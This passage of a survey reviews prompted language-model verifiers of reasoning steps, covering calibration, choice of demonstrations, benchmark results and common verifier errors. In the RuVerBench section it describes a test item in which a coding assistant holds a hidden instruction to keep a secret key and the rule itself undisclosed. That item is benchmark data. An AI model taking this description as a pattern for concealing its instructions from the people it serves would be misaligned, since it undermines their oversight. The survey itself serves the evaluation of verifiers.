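3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the empty input gets "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with 0.3, and a real step gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857 for "yes" and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.333 for "no". After rescaling, the probability of "yes" is

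0.857 / (0.857 + 1.333) ≈ 0.39,

so the verdict flips from accept to reject.

With only two labels, calibration is the same as moving the threshold from 0.5 to the probability of "yes" for the empty input, which here is 0.7. It therefore sets a threshold without any labelled data, but it can't change the ranking of the steps, so a faulty step that had a higher probability of "yes" than a sound one still does.

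Changing the threshold can improve accuracy a lot. For one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, moving it from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model had separated the reviews well and only the threshold was wrong. Across their tasks, calibration raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points. Lu and colleagues also found that calibration helped, although accuracy still varied greatly with the order of the examples. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022), the open model BLOOM, given four examples, averaged 71.7% without calibration, 75.9% with contextual calibration and 78.5% with a newer method. On some tasks, contextual calibration did slightly worse than no calibration.

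Calibrating with an empty input such as "N/A" causes a particular problem for verifiers. An unbiased classifier of film reviews should be undecided about "N/A", which contains no information about whether a film is good. But a good verifier should reject "N/A" as a reasoning step, because it is irrelevant and follows from nothing. If the verifier gives it a 0.2 probability of "yes", calibration treats this correct rejection as bias and lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the verifier would start to accept bad steps. Where the model's token probabilities are available, it is safer to set the threshold on a small set of labelled steps.

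Lu and colleagues chose a better order instead of correcting the output. The model first invents new inputs by continuing each of the candidate prompts. Each prompt then classifies all the invented inputs, and the method scores it by the entropy of its predictions,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ,

where *p*ᵥ is the share of inputs that get label *v*. (The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking.) An order that accepts 95% of the invented steps scores 0.29, and one that accepts 55% scores 0.99, so the method prefers the second. This improved results by 13% in relative terms across eleven classification tasks. It makes sense for a verifier only if roughly half of the invented steps deserve each verdict, and nobody has checked the labels of invented steps.

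For models that return only words, van den Burg and colleagues learn a mapping from the model's labels to human ones, using up to 100 labelled items per task. If the model's "good" usually corresponds to the raters' "average", the mapping replaces "good" with "average". This is useful for grading scales, and it raised agreement with people by an average of 142% in relative terms. It is of little use for a yes-or-no verifier, because the only possible mappings are to leave the verdicts alone, reverse them all, always accept or always reject.

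### Which examples to show

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed choosing different demonstrations for each new item. Their method uses a small model to find the labelled examples closest in meaning to the item, much as DeepEdit uses BERT, and puts them in the prompt. In a test on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly with the ten most similar examples and 31.0% with the ten least similar.

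The gain was smaller on film reviews, where accuracy rose from an average of 88.0% with random examples to 92.0% with similar ones. Liu and colleagues also tried skipping GPT-3 and taking a vote among the retrieved examples' labels. That scored 50.2%, about chance, so copying those labels can't by itself explain GPT-3's accuracy. When they first tuned the small retrieval model on sentiment, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 93.4%, but the vote alone then reached 92.5%. Most of the accuracy now came from the retrieval model, so a designer with that much labelled data should probably consider a trained verifier.

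*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies the selection of demonstrations as the most critical factor in in-context learning. *Order Matters* points out that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order. Similarity can also be a poor guide for choosing a verifier's demonstrations, because two lines about ticket prices may look alike to a retrieval model even if one has an arithmetic error and the other is irrelevant. The most useful demonstration for a verifier is probably a step with the same kind of error as the step being checked.

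Retrieval can also upset the balance of labels. If the four nearest examples are all sound, the prompt biases the verifier towards accepting the step being checked, and the bias may reverse for the next step. One solution is to retrieve the two nearest sound steps and the two nearest faulty ones. The faulty ones would then often be near misses. Liu and colleagues did not test this solution or any verification task, so it is a guess based on how retrieval and label balance each behave.

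### Tests on step verifiers and judges

*PRMBench* (2025) has the most direct evidence. It contains 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, and it tested three general models as step verifiers with zero, one and two demonstrations. The score combines the F1 for sound steps with the F1 for faulty ones, and people score 83.8:

| | No examples | One | Two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
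| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

No model's score moved by more than 1.4 points, far less than the 39-point swings of 2021. Small changes can still matter when choosing between models, since GPT-4o is slightly ahead with no examples but two points behind Gemini Thinking with two examples.

The experiment uses at most two demonstrations and reports no results for different choices or orders of them. A combined score could also hide the effect of the examples if they led a model to make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. The instruction may well matter more than the examples. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), rewording the instruction was enough to make a lenient judge of proofs strict.

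Van den Burg and colleagues provide evidence on whole chains. Across 29 judging tasks, adding one example per label changed average agreement with people by +0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet, +1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B and −1.4 for Llama 3 70B. Claude's average would have fallen slightly without the fluency task mentioned above. But these small averages conceal large changes on single tasks. Eight of the tasks asked whether a chain written by GPT-3 contained a contradiction or had missing steps, with chains from four datasets. Averaged over the four, accuracy was:

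| | Contradiction, no examples | Contradiction, with examples | Missing steps, no examples | Missing steps, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.7% | 87.2% | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.6% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.5% | 73.5% | 66.4% | 72.2% |

The demonstrations made Llama worse at judging contradictions and better at judging missing steps, and they had the opposite effects on Claude. Testing a set of demonstrations on one model, or for one constraint, would therefore have revealed little about its effects on the others.

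Even Claude's improvement on contradictions may have come from reporting fewer of them, without getting any better at finding them. On the chains for grade-school mathematics, Claude scored 84.53% with examples. Mixtral scored only 45.13%, but after van den Burg and colleagues applied their mapping, it also scored 84.53%, with the same standard deviation. The simplest explanation is that the mapping gave every chain the more common label, presumably "no contradiction", and that doing this alone would score 84.53%. On the other three datasets, Claude with examples scored slightly below the best mapped scores, which were nearly the same for all three models. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether Claude got better at finding contradictions, but the paper reports plain accuracy.

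Demonstrations have a clearer effect on consistency. When GPT-4 judged pairs of chatbot answers in 2023, its verdict often changed if the two answers swapped places. It was consistent on 65.0% of pairs with no examples and on 77.5% with three examples (one where the first answer wins, one where the second wins, and one tie). Its agreement with human judges stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 also became slightly more consistent with the examples, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. It favoured whichever answer came first on 16.2% of pairs, down from 50.0%, and whichever came second on 28.7%, up from 1.2%.

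Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to 128 examples in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* GPT-4o graded answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. With no examples, nearly half of its grades differed between two runs. Consistency rose steadily as they added examples that included a grade and an explanation. Consistency hardly changed when they kept four evaluated examples fixed and added only questions and answers without evaluations.

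It's harder to say whether the grades got better. The grades and explanations in the examples came from GPT-4o itself, so the prompt may have taught it to repeat its own habits. Song and colleagues measured quality by asking GPT-4o to compare explanations written with and without examples, and it preferred those written with them. This test is circular, and they could have avoided it by using the problems' answer key to check whether wrong answers got lower grades. They argue that high consistency may be enough for this kind of grading, but a verifier that accepts everything would be perfectly consistent and catch no errors.

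### Scoring answers against the demonstrations

Lee and colleagues use demonstrations in another way. Their method, ReFeri, chooses among several complete answers to a question without asking a model for a verdict. Let *X* be the demonstrations and *y* the new question together with one candidate answer. Bayes' rule gives

log P(*y*) = log P(*y* | *X*) − [log P(*X* | *y*) − log P(*X*)].

The "forward" term, log P(*y* | *X*), is high if the candidate answer is a likely continuation of the demonstrations. The "backward" term, in brackets, measures how much the candidate helps a model predict the demonstrations' own answers. To estimate it, ReFeri replaces each demonstration in turn with the candidate and checks how likely the removed demonstration's answer is given the new prompt.

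Suppose candidate A has a forward score of −40 and a backward score of 3, and candidate B has −42 and −2. Subtracting the backward score from the forward score gives A −43 and B −40, so ReFeri picks B, even though B made the demonstrations harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe the backward score as a check that the answer is consistent with the demonstrations, which suggests that a high score should count in a candidate's favour, yet the formula subtracts it. If a model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule perfectly, the right-hand side would always equal log P(*y*), and the demonstrations would add nothing. Any benefit must therefore come from the model estimating one side of the equation better than the other.

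With five candidates per question, ReFeri beat a random choice by 4.8 points on average over three models and seven datasets. The gain was 8.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3 for GPT-4o. In an ablation on 500 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.2% with a random choice, 77.6% with the forward score alone, 75.2% with the backward score alone and 77.8% with both. The full method also mixes in a direct estimate of the answer's probability, which raised the score to 78.2%. This suggests that most of the gain came from the forward score, which favors answers that were predictable to a model.

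ReFeri ranks answers relative to each other rather than verifying individual steps, so its score can't show that all five answers are wrong or which line contains the mistake. Turning the score into a verdict would require a threshold, and long answers would tend to fail it because the forward score adds up log-probabilities over every token.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out extended reasoning before they reply. The demonstrations in the coherence prompt go straight from a pair of steps to "yes" or "no", and such a model might imitate them and reason less. It could then miss more errors, since Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's verifiers missed most of the bad mathematics chains when they answered immediately.

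Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, found a pattern that fits this worry, though on a task that isn't verification. Models read part of a medical case report and had to predict the next clinical step, such as which test to order. Five examples that showed only the answers changed accuracy as follows:

| | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.2% | 47.0% |
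| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| MedReason-8B | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8% | 59.1% |

Four of the five open models lost about four to six points. The changes for the two versions of GPT-5.6 were well within the margin of error. Ben Shoham and colleagues think answer-only examples led the models to give short, under-reasoned replies. They didn't test examples that include reasoning, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

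Adding the reasoning doesn't always help either. Lee and colleagues gave five fully worked solutions as examples to a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.0% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 84.5% to 78.0% on an easier set. When ReFeri used the same solutions only to choose among answers that the model had written without examples, accuracy rose to 63.3% on the AIME problems and 90.0% on the easier set.

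*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for models of the same family. One worked example gave the best or nearly the best AIME results at most model sizes, while further examples rarely helped and often hurt. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of examples, one versus five. *Innate Reasoning* also uses a different baseline, a "direct" prompt, so some of its gain may come from asking for step-by-step reasoning rather than from the example. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so neither result is very precise.

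*From Harm to Help* (2025) tries to make an example more useful by adding a comparison that identifies the reasoning the example shares with the new question. The model can then use the example and comparison if they help. A verifier's prompt could similarly explain why each faulty step is faulty, but the paper's method is also for solving problems, and its value for verification is unknown.

The best evidence for step verification itself is the Gemini Thinking row in *PRMBench*. That model reasons before it answers, and adding two demonstrations raised its score by one point. This result covers only one model, from late 2024, but it shows none of the losses in *MedUPS*.

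### Choosing demonstrations for a verifier

The evidence supports some defaults, though little of it comes from verifiers:

| Choice | Reasonable default | Source of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Equal numbers of sound and faulty steps | Sentiment and topic classification, mostly with GPT-3 |
| Order | Mix the labels, and try more than one order | Text classification |
| Number | None, or a few | Step verifiers up to two examples; judges of whole answers beyond that |
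| Similarity | Steps from the same kind of problem | Question answering and sentiment classification |
| Hard negatives | Include near misses | A trained verifier, SAFE |
| Reasoning | Avoid bare verdicts if the model reasons first | Clinical prediction; mixed results in mathematics |

Balancing positive and negative demonstrations has no downside, so DeepEdit's default of two each is sensible even if the balance affects current models less than it affected GPT-3. SAFE improved when its training data included more of the errors it had been missing, but this supports putting near misses in a prompt less than it seems to, because four examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as hundreds in training. The best reason to include near misses is that they show where the designer sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable steps, which an easy negative such as *Dracula* and Lima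 can't do.

With a capable model, it makes sense to start with a clear instruction and no demonstrations, and to add demonstrations only if they improve its verdicts on labelled steps. The test should measure false acceptances and false rejections separately, and should include at least two orders of the same examples. If reordering the examples changes the acceptance rate a lot, the prompt is influencing the verdicts independently of the steps.

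Such a test can be fairly small if it only needs to detect large effects. If a verifier rejects 80% of 100 faulty steps, the standard error is 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a swing like those in the early GPT-3 experiments. A one-point change like those in *PRMBench* is much harder to detect, because reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 6,400 faulty steps. Running both prompts on the same steps reduces the number needed.

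## How often are the verdicts right?

In 2023, GPT-4 gave the right answer about half the time when it had to find the first mistake in solutions to simple puzzles. In 2026, the best prompted verifiers got well over 90% of their verdicts right on some tests. The models have improved a lot, but the newer tests also use different questions and scoring, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

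### Finding the first mistake in simple puzzles

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. Tyen and colleagues picked tasks where mistakes are unambiguous and people can spot them without expertise. At least three people labelled each chain for the first four tasks, and their agreement was almost perfect (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is complete agreement). A program labelled most of the bracket chains.

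In one chain, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. Its fourth step gives the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa, which leaves out hypochlorite. The final answer has all four words in the right order, but the chain still counts as faulty, and a verifier is correct only if it answers 4, the number of the faulty step. For a chain without mistakes, the verifier must answer that there are none.

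Tyen and colleagues tried three methods, each with three demonstrations in the prompt. In the first, the model reads the whole chain and gives the number of the faulty step. In the second, it answers yes or no for every step, and the first "no" marks the faulty one. In the third, it also judges every step, but reasons before each verdict. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with each method, next to more recent results for OpenAI's o3.

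| | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, each step | GPT-4, each step with reasoning | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 64.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 88.7% |
| Average | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% | 83.7% |

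GPT-4's best average, 52.87%, was the highest of the five models in the 2023 study. GPT-3.5 Turbo never averaged more than 14.78%. On word sorting with whole chains, it didn't locate any mistakes, and its score of 11.33% came entirely from the 34 of 300 chains that had no mistakes.

Reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on shuffled objects by 25 points but cut its accuracy on logical deduction by 57 points. A verifier's average accuracy over several tasks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them.

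Tyen and colleagues tested how accurate a verifier must be to be useful. They simulated verifiers of different accuracies and had PaLM 2 rewrite each chain from the supposed mistake onwards. On most tasks, once the verifier was about 60–70% accurate, rewriting fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. GPT-4's average accuracy was below that. A model that is usually right would need a better verifier, since it has more right answers to spoil.

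The o3 scores come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. These models did much better than GPT-4, but the test conditions differed. The reasoning models were given no demonstrations, while GPT-4's scores date from 2023 and were obtained with three. The paper also uses GPT-4's scores from judging whole chains, although asking it about each step had worked better. On shuffled objects, o3 leads by 30 points in the paper's table but by only about one point over GPT-4's best method. On arithmetic, o3 leads by at least 47 points whichever method GPT-4 used.

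Comparing two versions of the same model gives a better idea of what training in reasoning adds. Qwen3-30B-A3B comes in a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length, and an "Instruct" version, which doesn't. Thinking scored 50.8% on word sorting and Instruct scored 2.8%. Thinking was about 20 points ahead on each of logical deduction and brackets, but the two were within a point of each other on arithmetic and shuffled objects.

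Scores on those last two tasks may have reached a ceiling. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small open model, scored 91.4% on arithmetic and 92.0% on shuffled objects, nearly the same as o3. Since models of different sizes stop at about the same level, some of the remaining apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

### Checking named constraints

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower task of deciding whether a text meets one stated requirement. Each of the 2,458 items in its benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs a model's output with a requirement, and the verifier answers yes or no. The task resembles DeepEdit's checks, except that the verifier must search a long document for evidence instead of comparing two sentences.

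The items consist of 1,615 about research reports and 843 about coding trajectories, which are complete records of an AI agent's work on a programming task, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the trajectories average 49,400.

In one illustrative item, the verifier gave a plausible but wrong verdict. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key into the chat. The assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal such keys or mention the rule. It refuses, explaining that a strict rule prevents it. The verifier had to judge whether the assistant met the requirement not to disclose its hidden instructions. The assistant had mentioned the rule, so the right verdict is "no". The verifier said "yes" because the assistant had kept the key secret.

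Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the text. Two groups of people then labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Each model's score is its balanced accuracy in four categories of requirement, averaged. These are some of the 18 models:

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
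| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.49 | 90.50 |

The best models roughly match the people, but the human scores need careful reading. Labels that the two groups agree on count as correct, and when they disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them matches the final label. With 90.4% agreement, their average plain accuracy must therefore be about 95%, however many mistakes they share. A model that was right where both groups were wrong would be marked wrong. The average also hides a big difference on coding trajectories, where the hired annotators scored 94.76 and the researchers' internal group scored 86.24. GPT-5.4 scored between the two, clearly below the hired annotators.

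Every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on coding trajectories than on research reports. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.4, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. The human average also fell, by 4 points. The trajectories are seven times as long as the reports, which may explain the lower scores, but the two sets also differ in their requirements, prompts and balance of labels. Isolating the effect of length would require testing the same requirements on longer and shorter versions of the same material.

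Small differences between the leading models on coding trajectories don't mean much, because only 145 of the 843 requirements were unmet. Two of the four categories have about 90 requirements each, so if the unmet ones are spread evenly, each of those categories has about 16 unmet ones. One false acceptance in either category would lower a model's overall score by about 0.8 points, and four would eliminate GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini.

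The scores also depend on the prompt. In a trial on a fifth of the items, Peng and colleagues told the models to answer "yes" only if the text met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding trajectories, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Newer models have done better still on a similar task when working as agents instead of answering a single prompt. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests one such verifier, Sauron, which judged 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Its F1 score (here the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.95 with Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.94 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly accepted 21 criteria and wrongly rejected 44. Judging from its recall, those are about 3% of the unmet criteria and about 2% of the met ones. These results are excellent, but they measure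 the whole system, and a plain prompt might do worse.

### Checking steps in mathematics

*ProcessBench* also asks for the location of the first error. If *f* is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and *s* the share of sound solutions that it accepts, the benchmark's F1 score (the harmonic mean mentioned earlier) is

F1 = 2*fs* / (*f* + *s*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A verifier that accepts 90% of sound solutions but locates only 30% of first errors gets 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. A verifier that accepts everything gets 0 because it locates no errors.

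*GPRM* (2026) reports an average F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview was about as good as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-mini was better. All three models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current ability. The solutions they judged also came from older models. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the errors in these solutions come early, mostly in the first four steps on the two easier sets of problems.

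*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Most of the problems ask for a proof instead of a short answer. Stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote the solutions. After removing unsuitable ones, the researchers had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

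Labelling these took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, and three rounds of review followed. They applied a strict standard, under which a step was faulty if it contained an error, left out a necessary case, used a theorem whose conditions didn't hold, or relied on an earlier faulty step. By this standard, 1,080 steps were sound and 780 were faulty.

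The benchmark has three tasks. The verifier can judge every step, judge the whole solution (which passes only if every step does) or locate the first error. These are some of the results for prompted models, with no demonstrations in the prompt:

| | Every step, balanced accuracy | Whole solution, balanced accuracy | First error, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
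| o3 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.5 |

The weakest models were barely better than chance on single steps, mainly because they accepted nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B's respectable score of 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, which has easier mathematics, did not indicate that it could check proofs. More reasoning helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its accuracies on sound and faulty steps from 61.5 to 74.6.

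Claude Sonnet 4's first-error score of 39.3 is poor but far above chance. The solutions have about nine steps on average, so a verifier that output "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would find about 5% of the first errors and get an F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe first-error scores under 50 as worse than random guessing, which would be right if the task were only to detect whether a solution contained an error.

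Some models locate the first error better when they judge every step than when they are asked for it directly. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods, and working out the location from the step verdicts raised F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5 and from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step questions had similarly helped GPT-4 on the puzzles. However, F1 fell from 45.2 to 33.6 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

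The paper also concludes that checking a solution is easier than writing one. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps. Each model's verdicts usually matched the human labels on a larger share of steps than the model had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that wrote 70% of the steps correctly would match the labels on 70% of them just by accepting every step. To exceed that, it only has to reject more faulty steps than correct ones.

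More recent models can be almost perfect on small, precise claims. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models prove that pairs of computer programs do the same thing and judge the individual claims in their own proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments matched those of cvc5, an automated solver, on 99.98% of the claims, and GPT-6 Luna's matched on 98.23%. If nearly all the claims were true, a model that accepted everything would score almost as well, so these figures may overstate how well both models can tell true claims from false ones. Despite its high agreement with the solver, GPT-6 Luna produced a valid proof on its first attempt for only 45% of one set of program pairs and 36% of another.

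Most of the models in these tests are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026, so the scores, particularly those on *Hard2Verify*, probably understate what a prompted verifier can now do.

### Why the scores can't be compared directly

The same set of verdicts can score very differently depending on whether the verifier must locate an error or only say whether there is one. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's step verdicts give an F1 of 85.8 for single steps, 89.5 for whole solutions and 75.7 for the first error, where F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound items and accuracy on faulty ones. Whole solutions score highest because the verifier gets credit for rejecting a faulty solution even if it objects to the wrong step. So GPT-4's 52.87% on BIG-Bench Mistake, which required the exact step, would have been higher if the model had only needed to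 say whether each chain contained a mistake.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, reports step accuracy and first-error accuracy separately for this reason. Its step accuracy still needs careful interpretation because it pools the steps from every trajectory, so the longest trajectories count most. *Hard2Verify* has a related problem. Its 780 faulty steps come from 158 solutions, about five in each, and many are presumably faulty only because they build on an earlier mistake. A verifier that spots the first error can get several more verdicts right with little extra work.

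**Artificial or natural errors.** DeepEdit made the faulty items in its test by pairing unrelated sentences, and *PRMBench* had a language model insert errors into correct solutions. BIG-Bench Mistake, *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* use errors that models made on their own. Artificial errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, depending on how they were made, so high accuracy on one kind may not carry over to the other.

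Natural errors also vary in how hard they are to catch. On *Hard2Verify*, the three models that both wrote and verified solutions all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer, most easily. Mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger writer, were the hardest to catch overall. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests how well models check citations, GPT-5.4's recall was 97.7% on easy cases and 64.0% on hard ones. High reasoning effort raised these figures to 99.4% and 82.0%, so a test with only easy cases would have missed nearly all the benefit of reasoning.

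BIG-Bench Mistake reports plain accuracy on a set where most chains are faulty. Only 6 of its 300 logical deduction chains are sound, so the score on that task shows almost nothing about how often a verifier rejects sound chains. RuVerBench's coding trajectories have the opposite imbalance, with 83% of the requirements met, but Peng and colleagues account for this by using balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't reflect how common faulty steps are, which affects how often a rejection is correct. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 rejected 78.7% of the faulty steps and 5.65% of the sound ones. Because 42% of the steps were faulty, about nine in ten of its rejections were correct. If it checked 1,000 steps of which only 10 were faulty, with the same error rates, it would reject about 8 faulty steps and 56 sound ones, so only about one rejection in eight would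 be correct.

**Mistakes in the labels.** If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong at random, a perfect verifier scores 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 90.5%. The labels in *Hard2Verify* went through three rounds of review, but some errors probably remain because the material is so difficult. Its annotators were also allowed to use language models for help, which might have biased some labels towards the verdicts that models tend to give.

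*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes the same problem for answers to physics questions. Before experts recheck the items, a benchmark's error rate combines the models' real mistakes with the grader's mistakes and flaws in the questions or answer key. Label errors matter most when scores are high. On RuVerBench's research reports, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 are 3.3 points apart. The two groups of people disagreed on nearly 10% of the benchmark's labels before the researchers settled them.

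## What kinds of mistakes do prompted verifiers make?

Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. A verifier that accepts 95% of sound steps and rejects 65% of faulty ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%. So does one that accepts 65% of sound steps and rejects 95% of faulty ones, but the first accepts seven times as many faulty steps. Mistakes with different causes also need different fixes. For example, one verifier may accept a bad step because it never redid the calculation, while another may have identified a gap and filled it in.

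### Smaller models accept too much

The best evidence on the direction of error comes from Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They had six models judge proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Two of the judges were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series and two from Qwen3.5. Each judge was tested with an open-ended prompt, a strict step-by-step prompt and one based on a marking scheme. The models judged whole proofs, so the results may not carry over exactly to single steps.

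Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 points higher than the larger ones, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper calls accepting a flawed proof a "false negative".) Nearly all of the smaller models' deficit therefore came from accepting flawed proofs. Some of these errors are forgivable, since most of the proofs were marked out of 7 and anything below full marks counted as flawed.

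*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, also finds that language models used as judges lean towards accepting. In one test it cites, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Some prompted verifiers, though, reject many sound solutions. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open models on *ProcessBench* solutions with extended reasoning switched off. Ministral-3-14B rejected 69% of the sound solutions, and two Qwen3.6 models rejected 19% and 23%. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models each rejected about 6%.

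### How a wrong verdict comes about

A prompted verifier can repeat a flawed step and approve it without checking it. In an example from Naik and colleagues, a proof combines inequalities in an invalid way, and gpt-oss-120B restates the combination and approves it. A simpler case would be a proof that goes from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* to *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*. That step fails for 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, since it would make 1 less than −3. A verifier making this mistake might write "subtracting the inequalities gives *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*, which is correct."

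The same thing happens with single steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59. Qwen3-8B restated the step in words and accepted it without redoing the arithmetic.

**Verifiers sometimes fill in missing arguments.** Another proof in the study by Naik and colleagues leaves out part of a case analysis. The verifier invents the missing justification and accepts the proof. Suppose a proof establishes a claim for even numbers and then declares it true for all whole numbers. A capable model may work out the odd case itself and end up judging the theorem instead of the proof. One of the study's prompts, "Proof Repair", uses this tendency by telling the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repairs.

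A verifier can also miss a gap in the reasoning. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as a general identity. The verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Prompted verifiers sometimes treat partial evidence as enough, as Peng and colleagues found by reading wrong verdicts on their stated requirements. One requirement was that a table row give a study's title, its F-test and its industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked this as met, although the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake on a requirement to merge repetitive software tests, because the coding assistant had merged some of them.

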